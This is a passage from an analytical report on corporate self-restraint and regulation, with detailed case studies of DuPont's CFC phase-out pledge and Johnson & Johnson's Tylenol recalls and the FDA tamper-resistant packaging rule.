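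A simpler example shows how an early investment can have this effect. Suppose a strict standard brings benefits of 10 and costs an industry 7, while a moderate standard brings benefits of 7 and costs 5. A regulator that wants the largest net benefit chooses the strict standard, which yields 3 rather than 2. Now suppose the industry has already spent 5 on equipment that meets the moderate standard but cannot meet the strict one. Moving to the strict standard would add only 3 in benefits and cost another 7, because the industry would have to replace the equipment. The regulator therefore accepts the moderate standard, and society gets a net benefit of 2 instead of 3.

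The longer a government waits between passing a law and setting the detailed standard, the more time firms have to make such investments. Lutz and colleagues warn against long delays.

Restraint can also lead to a stricter standard if it makes further improvement cheaper. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models a regulator that announces a standard, sees which technologies firms develop and then revises the standard. Suppose restraint again costs an industry z²/20, and society values each unit at 1. The regulator sets the standard at 10, where the cost of one more unit equals its value, and the industry pays 5. If the industry then finds a method that halves the cost of every level, the regulator raises the standard to 20, and the industry pays 10, twice as much as before the invention.

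A firm that cuts pollution cheaply to keep a rule away gives the regulator a reason to demand more if the rule comes anyway. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it makes trying to forestall a rule risky. Firms that foresee it may hide or delay improvements. Puller cites claims that American carmakers delayed emission standards for several years in the 1970s by moving slowly on new technology.

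A firm with a cost advantage over its rivals may welcome a stricter standard. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher energy rules. But regulators do not always set a standard as strict as the leading firm could meet. According to Puller, when the Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it worried that requiring the best firm's level of efficiency would harm competition.

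Greener firms may also receive gentler treatment under existing rules. Innes and Sam describe a model by Maxwell and Decker in which a firm that invests in cheaper pollution control is less likely to face enforcement, which gives it a reason to invest. This may be a sensible use of inspectors' time, since a firm that can comply cheaply has less reason to break the law. Maxwell and colleagues note that courts, too, are often more lenient with polluters that have their own audit and compliance programmes. A firm may therefore restrain itself to win officials' goodwill, rather than to prevent or prompt a new rule.

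### Telling forestalling from rule-seeking

A firm that wants to prevent a rule and a firm that wants one may make the same announcement, so their lobbying is better evidence of what they want. A firm trying to prevent a rule will argue that voluntary action has made a law unnecessary. The chemical maker Union Carbide, for example, used its industry's voluntary programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices, according to a 1990 article that Maxwell and colleagues cite. A firm that wants a rule asks the government to bind its competitors, and may seek benefits that it can collect only if the rule passes, such as the credit for past emissions cuts that Alcoa wanted in climate legislation.

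A firm may back a weak rule to avoid a strong one, so its support for some kind of law doesn't establish that it wants strong regulation. Comparing the rule it backs with what it already does and with the stricter proposals it opposes helps to judge its support.

The firm's attitude to enforcement is also evidence of its motive. A firm that wants to burden its competitors needs inspections and penalties that apply to them, because they could otherwise ignore the rule. A firm trying to forestall regulation usually prefers to choose its own methods and judge its own progress, but it may accept some outside control because citizens will not give up a campaign in return for a promise they do not believe. Some European firms, for example, have signed voluntary agreements with governments that threaten regulation if the firms miss their targets. A firm's willingness to accept a public enforcer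 with power over the whole industry is therefore better evidence of its motive than its willingness to accept outside control over itself.

Firms that want to forestall a rule also have good reason to act together. Suppose five equal firms cause the harm in the first example, and one of them does everything the rule would require. Its restraint is worth 2 to citizens, but they can still gain 8 by organising at a cost of 4, so they do. A trade body can get the other four firms to join in. After Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, released toxic chemicals that killed thousands of people, a survey by the American chemical industry's association found that the public trusted the industry about as little as tobacco or nuclear power. The association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of health, safety and environmental commitments that every member had to accept. Lyon says forestalling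 government intervention was one of its main goals. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) likewise describes self-regulation as a way for industries to persuade legislators that they can police themselves.

A joint commitment, whether by chemical makers or AI developers, is therefore better suited to forestalling regulation than one firm's sacrifice, unless that firm is so large that its own restraint removes most of the harm. A firm's motives can also change. It may first try to prevent a rule, then support one once it decides that some rule is inevitable, so its lobbying in the years before it restrained itself deserves as much attention as its lobbying afterwards.

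## DuPont and the phase-out of CFCs

DuPont opposed limits on CFCs for twelve years, supported a moderate limit for eighteen months, and then pledged to stop making them. People still disagree about whether scientists, regulators or the prospect of a better market changed the company's position, and about how much the pledge contributed to the 1990 treaty amendments.

### The 1975 pledge and the aerosol ban

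In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs destroy ozone. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. Molina and Rowland argued that the gases drift up to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, converting ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground.

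DuPont vice-president Raymond McCarthy told Congress that year that the idea was "purely speculative", according to the magazine Multinational Monitor (1990). In June 1975 the company advertised in the New York Times that it would stop production if "reputable evidence" showed that some fluorocarbons endangered health by depleting ozone. Greenpeace (1997) quotes the advertisement in a hostile history of the company. The promise cost DuPont nothing at the time, set no threshold for the evidence, and left DuPont to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

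DuPont also joined other chemical makers in funding $3–5 million of academic research, and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. Meanwhile, it warned that businesses connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans and contributed over $8 billion a year to the economy.

Johnson Wax and other consumer-products companies turned away from CFC aerosols in 1975, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Johnson Wax bought CFCs rather than making them, so its suppliers bore much of the cost of its decision. Aerosol makers also faced few technical obstacles to using other propellants.

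By the time federal agencies proposed to phase out non-essential aerosol uses, demand was already falling and companies had less to lose from a ban. Johnson Wax therefore probably made the 1978 rule easier to adopt. But politicians were also acting independently. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, New York required warning labels, and a federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment.

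Most European governments rejected the American approach, and producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other US producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the American ban. They were left with more factories than they needed, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade. The ban had put DuPont at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, and the company insisted afterwards that any further limits be international.

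### From resistance to a treaty

In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its controls beyond aerosols and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which joined producers with the many businesses that used their chemicals. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) explains that small firms in every congressional district had more influence over legislators than a few chemical giants. Senator John Chafee remembered "a parade of CFC users" telling him that he would ruin their refrigeration businesses.

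The scientific case also weakened for a time. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but in 1982 and 1983 it lowered the figure to between 2 and 4 percent. The Reagan administration had little interest in new controls. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, which were too expensive to compete with CFCs.

A low forecast of ozone loss depended partly on a forecast of CFC sales. DuPont representatives told scientists that the market was mature and would no longer grow. When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in 1984 that it was expanding, a DuPont manager publicly called him irresponsible. Cicerone was right, and world output grew by about 6 or 7 percent a year over the next few years. DuPont officials told Linden that they had not foreseen the growth until 1986 because sales had been flat between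 1980 and 1983. Robert Watson, a leading ozone specialist who had believed the industry's assurances, later accused it of "stating lies". Whether or not that is fair, DuPont was the world's largest seller of CFCs and was better placed than Watson to notice rising demand.

In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. The following summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. DuPont's managers accepted their conclusion that production should stay at its existing level. Steed and the director of the Alliance also believed strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 the Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont, which had waited for the Alliance to go first,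 did the same.

Maxwell and Briscoe consider the cap on production the critical moment in the controversy, though it may look like a mild concession. A business whose supplier may soon run short of a chemical has good reason to look for a substitute, even at a higher price. DuPont and other producers understood that freezing production was the first step toward replacing CFCs.

DuPont still wanted the change to take twenty to thirty years, while EPA wanted a complete phase-out in ten. At this stage DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol's 50 percent cut, a compromise, partly to forestall stricter American legislation. It also wanted assurances from US officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

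### Production before the treaty

A company that expects a treaty to limit a chemical may have a reason to make more of it beforehand. Treaties often measure cuts from a past year's output, so a producer that made more in that year is allowed to make more afterwards. The Montreal Protocol used 1986 as its baseline year.

Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for such behaviour in figures for the two main CFCs from 1958 to 1987. They treated the United States and the other producing countries (mostly European, plus Japan) as two competitors, each setting its output in response to the other's. After allowing for oil prices and economic growth, they estimated how many tons each side added when the other made one ton more.

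| Period | Tons added by the US per extra ton elsewhere | Tons added elsewhere per extra US ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1974 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1975–1982 | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 1983–1987 | 0.58 | 1.78 |

Before the Montreal Protocol, American CFC producers became less aggressive, while foreign producers became more aggressive. Auffhammer and colleagues estimate that the net effect was an extra 200,000 tons of CFCs in the four years before the treaty, about 1 percent of all ever made.

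Most of the change, however, took place between the first two periods, before serious negotiations began. The American aerosol ban is an obvious explanation for this earlier shift, since foreign producers took the customers that American ones had lost. The 200,000-ton estimate compares the last period with the first, so it includes the earlier shift and probably overstates what companies did in anticipation of the treaty. The figures also don't separate DuPont from other American producers. But they do give some reason to doubt that US firms inflated their output to secure a generous starting point. They also suggest that a first mover that cuts production before governments choose the base year may have to make further cuts from a lower level than its competitors.

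### March 1988

On 22 February 1988 Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger challenged DuPont to honour its 1975 pledge. The chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the pledge in his reply of 4 March but wrote that scientific evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". According to a longer extract in Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, he added that there was no available measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

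This position was already hard to defend for Antarctica. C&EN (1988), a chemists' magazine, reported that instruments on a research aircraft flown into the ozone hole in September 1987 recorded chlorine monoxide at about 500 times its normal concentration while ozone fell sharply. But conditions in Antarctica are unusual, and a company looking for reasons to wait could argue that the rest of the world might be different.

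On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, undercut most of that argument by reporting that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by as much as 6 percent in winter. Earlier models had predicted such losses only in the long term. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed immediately advised the head of DuPont's CFC division to curtail production, because the stratosphere would recover only if CFCs almost entirely disappeared. Senior managers agreed in less than a week.

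DuPont announced its decision on 24 March, twenty days after Heckert's letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company had calculated that ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Montreal Protocol, even if governments made the required cuts in five years instead of ten. DuPont hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years, and by 1989 it aimed to end CFC production by 2000.

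McFarland had presumably seen much of the panel's evidence before Heckert replied to the senators. He may have been unable to share it before publication, but Heckert's letter still suggests that the company was in no hurry to find out whether the evidence would undermine its position.

Political pressure was also growing. Congress was considering bills that went beyond the Protocol, and Baucus had scheduled hearings for the following week. DuPont officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them, but when they visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs argued internally that other producers would publicly withdraw from CFCs if DuPont did not act.

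### How the pledge reached London

After governments signed the Protocol, the main argument against a complete phase-out was that it could not be done. Producers and users said that substitutes would take a long time to develop and that some uses were essential. Falkner argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont's pledge was the key event in changing this view. DuPont had the largest research programme, so when it endorsed a phase-out, other companies found it harder to call one impossible.

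At least one important official drew this conclusion, since the head of the EPA publicly took the pledge as a sign that substitutes could soon be available. But the process was already under way before the pledge. In 1986 the industry conceded that substitutes could be ready within five years, which strengthened the case for a phase-out before the Protocol existed.

The pledge also divided the industry. The companies that used CFCs had been DuPont's political allies since 1980, and they now worried that nobody would supply chemicals for the billions of dollars' worth of equipment they already owned. Most of them still said that the Protocol went far enough. DuPont urged other producers to join it, and three weeks later makers of foam food packaging agreed to give up CFCs. They chose a replacement that DuPont and another chemical maker, Allied, had recently put on the market, according to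 the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, so the agreement also brought DuPont business. The panel's alarming report may have done as much as DuPont to bring about the agreement.

DuPont's influence on Hoechst, West Germany's largest CFC producer, is mostly inferred. In December 1988 Hoechst said it supported an eventual phase-out and committed to ending its own production by 1999. Falkner describes Hoechst as following DuPont's lead, but the more immediate prompt was a parliamentary commission that had just called for a 95 percent cut. Greenpeace had also been campaigning against the company for about a year. Hoechst had little to lose, because CFCs brought in about 0.5 percent of its revenue and it was moving out of low-profit bulk chemicals anyway. It could easily have made the same decision without DuPont's example.

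In April 1989 Hoechst and Solvay, the only other German producer, brought their phase-out date forward to 1995. They asked their government to seek the same reductions across Europe so that competitors would face the same conditions. The economics of raising rivals' costs would predict this request from firms that had already committed themselves. Hoechst stopped production in 1994, the first chemical company to do so.

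Falkner gives Hoechst a large part in turning the European Community from a reluctant participant into a leader, but the timing limits how large that part can have been. The Community agreed in early March 1989 to end CFC production by 2000, a month before Hoechst adopted its 1995 target, so only its weaker declaration of December 1988 could have affected that decision. West Germany, where industry and government worked closely together, did press the other members to go further, but environmental campaigns were also growing stronger across Europe.

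One day after the Community's decision, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would phase out CFCs by 2000 if safe substitutes were available. The timing suggests that Europe influenced the announcement, but American policy had already begun to change. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992) cites press reports that the head of the EPA called for a total ban in September 1988. If DuPont changed the American position, it probably did so in those first six months.

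In May 1989 the parties to the Protocol issued a non-binding declaration in Helsinki. Expert panels working for the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) then supplied much of the technical basis for an amendment. One panel concluded that the world could cut its use of the controlled CFCs by more than 95 percent by 2000. Its members included industry experts, so companies directly helped judge what was possible. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) listed a complete phase-out among the options for governments, and Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told delegates that the reports showed the Protocol must be strengthened.

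DuPont contributed little to some of the progress on which the experts relied. Johnson Wax was again among the first to act, this time in Europe, where it began selling aerosols as "ozone friendly". Other companies abandoned the partial substitutes that chemical producers had hoped to sell them. European aerosol makers were soon on course to cut their use of CFCs by 90 percent by the end of 1990.

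When governments met in London in June 1990, the European Community wanted to end CFC use by 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. DuPont doubted that 1997 was feasible. The parties chose 2000, which was also DuPont's target. DuPont may therefore have helped put a phase-out on the agenda and then helped make it slower than the Europeans wanted.

The pledge also did nothing to solve one of the hardest problems in the London negotiations. Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to use more, and they wanted money and technology in return for giving them up. Industrialised countries agreed to set up a fund and promised to make technology easier to obtain. But they refused to make companies license it, which protected DuPont's position in the new chemicals.

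DuPont's attitude to the timetable remained mixed. In 1991 its executives encouraged EPA to speed up the American phase-out. That same year, according to The Pop History Dig's *Applause for Du Pont?*, the company fought a shareholder resolution that asked it to stop by 1995. Bush later moved the American deadline to the end of 1995. By 1993 DuPont planned to stop in 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year after car makers warned that 140 million vehicles still needed CFCs for air conditioning.

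### What the phase-out cost DuPont

DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, or 2 percent of its 1987 revenue, and its profit margins on them were below the company average. Because the Montreal Protocol already required a cut of about half, DuPont's phase-out pledge gave up perhaps another $300 million a year in sales at 1988 prices, or 1 percent of revenue. The decision put the CFC division's survival at stake but was fairly small for the company as a whole.

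The higher price of substitutes could make up for a large fall in volume. At the lowest projected price, five times that of CFCs, DuPont needed to sell only a fifth as much to bring in the same revenue. Replacing 40 percent of its old volume at that price would double its revenue to $1.2 billion. Profit might not rise as much, since substitutes were harder to make and the new plants cost hundreds of millions of dollars. DuPont also spent more than $30 million on substitute research in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. But the head of its CFC division spoke of "a tremendous market potential", and in September 1988 the company hoped to reach the new markets before its competitors, the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone* reported.

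The windfall profits tax then took part of the extra money that DuPont and other producers could earn as the treaty made CFCs scarce.

Congress also restricted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that DuPont was counting on. HCFCs contain hydrogen, so they break down sooner than CFCs and less of their chlorine reaches the stratosphere. DuPont argued that refrigeration and air conditioning could not give up CFCs quickly without HCFCs, and that even the threat of regulation would discourage companies from building plants to make them. Congress nevertheless adopted an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used HCFC. In London, governments agreed only to a non-binding goal of ending HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. In 1992 they adopted earlier, binding limits.

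The electronics industry did more damage to DuPont's plans. It had described CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, as essential, and chemical companies expected it to be especially hard to replace. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm, Petroferm, announced a cleaner made from natural ingredients. Other manufacturers soon found their own ways to do without CFC-113. World consumption fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. DuPont probably contributed to this through its own pledge, which made it clear to customers that they could not rely on CFCs for much longer.

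Hoechst was similarly disappointed. It had invested in a chlorine-free refrigerant, but by 1996 hydrocarbon systems, which Greenpeace had promoted, made up 90 percent of the German household refrigerator market.

Producers did keep most of the market for large cooling systems. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont and the other big producers gained substantially from the treaty. Falkner is more doubtful, noting that the producers lost a profitable niche and had to pay for the conversion. Neither compares DuPont's profits on substitutes with what it would have earned from CFCs, so it remains uncertain whether the company gained overall.

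### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it was following the science, and the events of March 1988 support this quite well. Between Heckert's letter and the announcement, the evidence of ozone loss changed, while the price of CFCs and the prospects for substitutes hardly did. DuPont's scientists recommended the phase-out, and its managers approved it within days. Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC division, said it "felt good" to tell his family about the decision (Abbotts 1990, *Making of the Ozone Hole*).

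Haas offers a broader version of this explanation, arguing that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, which he calls an epistemic community, persuaded both the US government and DuPont. Once both had acted, other governments and companies had to decide under changed circumstances.

But other companies saw the same findings and did not act. Falkner points out that the panel neither proved the theory conclusively nor recommended a policy, and most CFC users kept defending the Protocol as a reasonable compromise. DuPont also expected the findings to speed up regulation, so the timing alone does not show that the science persuaded the company.

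Maxwell and Briscoe's commercial explanation is strongest in accounting for DuPont's behaviour over several years. DuPont opposed American limits that would have helped European rivals, then supported international limits that created a market for its substitutes. It defended HCFCs for as long as it could, and it benefited when governments refused to require companies to license their technology. This pattern fits a company that wanted regulation on terms favourable to itself.

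Commercial interest and the expectation of regulation probably account for most of DuPont's change in 1986. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the timing of its pledge in March 1988. The Protocol was already set to shrink the CFC market, and DuPont could have kept selling its permitted share while it developed substitutes. The panel's report best explains why the pledge came then and not a year or two later.

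DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, so their expiry cannot explain why the company gave up CFCs some forty years later, as a popular version of the commercial explanation claims. Tolba encouraged this idea in 1990, when he said that the industry had supported the Protocol because CFCs were "no longer protected by patents". Company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part. The lack of patents did give DuPont a reason to prefer substitutes, because CFCs had become a commodity that several companies made and sold cheaply, while few competitors had the expertise to make substitutes. But DuPont had had that reason long before it decided to give up CFCs.

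Falkner focuses less on companies' motives than on their influence over the treaty, which he attributes to "technological power", the ability to decide which technologies reach the market and when. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they depended on companies to find out how quickly a phase-out could happen. On this account, DuPont's pledge would have mattered even if it had been cynical, because it changed what officials believed was possible. But anyone who could find another solution had the same power. The electronics firms showed that they could do without CFC-113 while chemical companies were still looking for a replacement, and Falkner argues that conflicts between businesses limited what the producers could achieve.

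Greenpeace gives DuPont little credit, describing its strategy as denial and delay, followed by an attempt to dominate the market for replacements. DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if they were shown to be harmful, then spent more than a decade disputing the evidence, organising opposition to controls and telling scientists that sales would not grow. Linden calculates that the world produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988, and those gases go on destroying ozone for decades. Even in 1992, DuPont promised to end sales only in the United States and other developed countries. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council was kinder on the day of the announcement, saying it was better for DuPont to change its position late than not at all.

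DuPont was only partly responsible for the delay. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimates of ozone depletion in the early 1980s, and the Reagan administration needed little persuading not to regulate CFCs. But the company's earlier conduct affects how much credit it deserves for the London amendments. Officials took its pledge seriously partly because DuPont had led the resistance for so long, and part of what the pledge achieved was to end DuPont's own opposition.

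## The Tylenol recall and tamper-resistant packaging

Johnson & Johnson recalled its Tylenol capsules nationwide six days after poisoned ones began killing people, whereas DuPont took more than a decade to give up CFCs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a packaging rule for the whole industry a month after the recall. The poisonings, which also prompted the recall, explain the rule better than the recall does.

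### From the first deaths to the relaunch

On 29 September 1982, several people in the Chicago suburbs collapsed after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, a painkiller sold in capsules that could be pulled apart. Someone had filled some of the capsules with cyanide. Seven people died, the youngest a twelve-year-old girl. The poisoned capsules came from two factories, in Pennsylvania and Texas, but all the deaths occurred around Chicago within three days, so investigators concluded that the poisoner had most likely tampered with bottles and put them back on shop shelves. The bottles had snap-on caps and came in unsealed cardboard boxes. This packaging met every federal requirement.

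Later accounts disagree about the scope of the company's recall. Pharmacy Times's *Changes in the Law Result From OTC Drug Product Tampering* (2022) describes an immediate nationwide recall, and HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* says the company recalled all Tylenol products. O'Dwyer's *NYT Foster Obit Repeats Tylenol PR Myths* (2013), which criticizes the company's public relations, points out that the recall at first covered only two lots.

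FDA commissioner Arthur Hull Hayes gave Congress a more reliable account on 15 October. His testimony and the Federal Register text of the packaging rule are in an Alaska Senate file on a tampering bill, which has a covering letter by Ziegler (1983). The table combines these documents with reports from the time.

| Date in 1982 | Johnson & Johnson and the drug industry | Government |
|---|---|---|
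| 30 September | Company withdraws one lot nationwide | FDA warns consumers not to take Extra-Strength capsules |
| 1 October | Company withdraws a second lot nationwide, and all Extra-Strength capsules around Chicago | FDA repeats its warning at a press conference |
| 4 October | Company's chairman proposes a wider recall | FBI and FDA advise against it; Cook County, which includes Chicago, requires sealed containers |
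| 5 October | Company recalls all Tylenol capsules nationwide | Health secretary tells the FDA to draft a packaging rule |
| 14 October | Trade association recommends a federal standard | |
| 15 October | | House subcommittee holds a hearing |
| 5 November | | FDA publishes its rule |
| 11 November | Company presents its new sealed package | |

*The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) explains the hesitation over a national recall on 4 October. The FBI thought a recall would show the poisoner that he could cripple a large company, and the FDA thought it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. That evening the FDA learned that a man in Oroville, California, had fallen ill after taking Tylenol capsules that turned out to contain strychnine. The next day it agreed to the recall. The company kept selling Tylenol tablets and offered them in exchange for capsules.

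Moore puts the recall at 31 million bottles, worth over $100 million at retail prices. Behof (1982) wrote in the Chicago Sun-Times that the company destroyed 22 million. The larger figure may include bottles that customers had already finished or thrown away. The FDA tested about 1.7 million capsules from around the country and found no cyanide outside the Chicago area, so the national recall probably did more to reassure people than to remove poisoned capsules.

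### The packaging rule

The FDA's rule covered most over-the-counter medicines, as well as mouthwashes and a few other cosmetics. It exempted skin treatments, toothpaste and insulin. Each package had to have a seal or other barrier that would show damage if opened, and a label telling buyers what to look for. Manufacturers could choose the method, and the FDA listed eleven examples, including blister packs and foil seals under the cap. Manufacturers could not call a package "tamper-proof", because the FDA thought any package could be tampered with.

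Capsules and liquids had to meet the packaging requirement from February 1983. The deadline for tablets, which are harder to poison without leaving a trace, was May. Shops had until February 1984 to clear old stock.

Some accounts combine the FDA's regulation with the Federal Anti-Tampering Act of 1983, which made it a federal crime to tamper with consumer products. Of the two, only the regulation set packaging requirements for manufacturers, so it is the industry-wide rule in this case.

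### What caused the rule

The FDA said it issued the rule in response to the Chicago deaths. It said the copycat poisonings made the rule more urgent but were "not the initial impetus". The agency gave the same explanation when it revisited the rule in FDA (1994) and FDA (1998). This official explanation may leave out political reasons, but the dates support it.

On 4 October the FDA was still advising against a national recall. The next day, when the company announced one, Health Secretary Richard Schweiker told the agency to start drafting a packaging rule. Ultimate70s' *Tuesday October 5, 1982*, a digest of New York Times stories, lists the recall alongside a joint plan by government and industry for federal packaging rules. The recall could have prompted the rule only if officials and drug companies reacted to it within hours. The rule let capsules stay on sale.

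Johnson & Johnson presented its new package six days after the FDA published the rule, so the package could not have been the rule's model, at least publicly. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Cyanide, Tylenol and How Free Markets Make You Safer* argues that drug companies changed their packaging to compete with Johnson & Johnson, well before the FDA required it. The institute, an advocacy group, dates the first FDA rule to 1989, seven years too late, but it may be partly right about competition, though competition would explain the new packages better than the rule. The FDA expected that many, and probably most, of the products without adequate packaging would have switched even without a federal rule, to reassure customers or to comply with local laws.

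Local laws help explain why the rule was national and came so quickly. Cook County passed its ordinance the day before the national recall, and Chicago's city council was soon considering a similar proposal. Hayes warned Congress that conflicting local laws could make it impracticable to sell medicines nationwide. Manufacturers might have needed different packages for different places, and they would have competed for a limited supply of packaging machines. The FDA's rule overrode any state or local packaging requirement that differed from it.

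The drug industry also wanted a federal standard. At the FDA's request, the Proprietary Association, which represented makers of non-prescription medicines, formed a committee on product security. Its technical experts met on 7 and 11 October, and on 14 October its board recommended a federal standard that would let manufacturers choose their own method. The FDA adopted this approach. It considered speed essential, so it issued the rule without the usual public comment period. It was confident that the requirements were reasonable partly because it had discussed them with the industry. The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982) described the government as "backed by the pharmaceutical industry".

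Johnson & Johnson supported the effort. In its *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982), sent two days before the rule appeared, the company said regulation was needed to restore consumer confidence and provide "a rational framework" for selling medicines nationwide. Any influence the company had on the rule probably came more from this cooperation than from the recall.

Raising rivals' costs is an unlikely motive for Johnson & Johnson. The company expected its new packaging to cost 2.4 cents a package, less than half of 1 percent of the roughly $5.50 price of a jar of 100 Extra-Strength capsules. The FDA estimated that the whole industry would pay $20–40 million a year for about two billion packages. By November 1986 the Proprietary Association put the industry's total spending at between $500 million and $1 billion, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand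 archive. That figure includes new equipment and even some new plants, and a trade association has reason to overstate it. Even if accurate, it does not show that competitors paid more per package than Johnson & Johnson did. The company had more to gain from restoring public trust in medicines generally.

The poisonings gave the company a reason to recall its capsules and the FDA a reason to regulate packaging. Because a company can clear shelves in days and an agency needs weeks to write even an urgent rule, the recall would have come first even if it had no influence on the rule. DuPont's pledge raises a similar problem, because the same report on ozone loss put pressure on both DuPont and governments.

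An earlier FDA rule suggests that the agency did not need a company's example to regulate packaging. It already required seals on eye medicines, a rule it attributed to contamination by people who opened them in shops and put them back on the shelves. The Tylenol recall may even have reduced the pressure for stricter regulation, because the FDA could more easily give manufacturers several months to change their packaging once the product people feared most was off the shelves.

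### The second poisoning

The new packaging did not prevent another poisoning. On 8 February 1986, a 23-year-old woman in Westchester County, New York, died after taking an Extra-Strength Tylenol capsule containing cyanide, as the Los Angeles Times' *Packaging Firms* reported. Johnson & Johnson recalled its capsules again and stopped selling non-prescription medicines in capsule form. It replaced them with caplets, solid tablets shaped like capsules, which it had introduced in 1984.

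This was a greater sacrifice of future business than the 1982 recall, after which the company brought capsules back within months. Capsules were also profitable. According to Moore, an Extra-Strength capsule sold for about 5.5 cents in 1982, a cent more than a tablet, and a financial analyst credited capsules with much of the growth in spending on painkillers. If caplets sold at the price of tablets, the company would have lost about 18 percent of its revenue from each customer who switched, on top of the cost of the recalled stock and the revenue from any customers who left.

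The company could have tried to make capsules safer instead. It had already turned down a capsule from the manufacturer R.P. Scherer, which used sound waves to seal the halves together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Rejected New Tamper-Resistant Capsule in 1984*. After the 1986 death, it looked at such methods again but still thought someone might be able to tamper with the capsules.

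Regulators did not ban capsules for Johnson & Johnson's competitors. The Proprietary Association called abandoning them premature. According to the Pink Sheet's *PA Forestalled Congressionally Mandated Ad Warnings for Aspirin Products in Lobbying Effort*, the association pointed to packaging improvements since 1982, such as outer boxes made of cardboard that rips more easily. In February 1989 the FDA strengthened its tamper-resistant packaging rule. The FDA's *CPG Sec. 450.500* (1992), a guide to enforcing the rule, explains that two-piece capsules now needed two tamper-resistant features, unless the manufacturer sealed the capsules themselves. Tylenol's 1982 package had three: glued box flaps, a plastic band around the cap and a foil seal beneath it. A competitor could therefore comply in 1989 with fewer barriers than Johnson & Johnson had already found inadequate. In 1998 the FDA still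 allowed two-piece capsules but also required manufacturers to seal them.

No matching industry-wide rule followed Johnson & Johnson's costly withdrawal in 1986. The company gave up more of its future business than in 1982, yet the government took longer to act and changed less. If the company's sacrifice had been the main cause of regulation, the response should have been stronger in 1986.

The circumstances of the two poisonings explain the difference better. Seven people died in 1982, when no federal packaging standard covered most of these medicines, and the industry asked for one. By the time one person died in 1986, a standard already existed, and the industry's trade association wanted to keep capsules. FDA officials urged calm, according to Drug Topics' *Amid tampering crisis magazine urges caution*. Two more people later died from poisoned capsules of Excedrin, another painkiller,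 and that did not lead to a ban either. But many companies had voluntarily stopped selling medicines in capsules by the end of 1986, so a ban would have changed less. Two episodes are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

### What Johnson & Johnson lost and gained

The company put the cost of the 1982 recall at $100 million before tax and $50 million after. Most of this went to buying bottles back and shipping them for disposal. The company also expected to spend $30–40 million on free replacements and discount coupons.

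The loss of customers was potentially much more serious. Tylenol had about 35 percent of a $1 billion painkiller market and had brought in an estimated 15 to 20 percent of Johnson & Johnson's profits in 1981. Sales of Tylenol products fell 80 percent at first, and American Home Products ran its factories around the clock to make more Anacin-3, a competing painkiller.

The poisonings, however, caused most of these lost sales. In a company survey, 87 percent of Tylenol users realised that the manufacturer was not to blame for the deaths, but 61 percent of respondents still said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules in future. Many of the recalled bottles might never have sold, so recalling them cost the company less than their retail value suggests.

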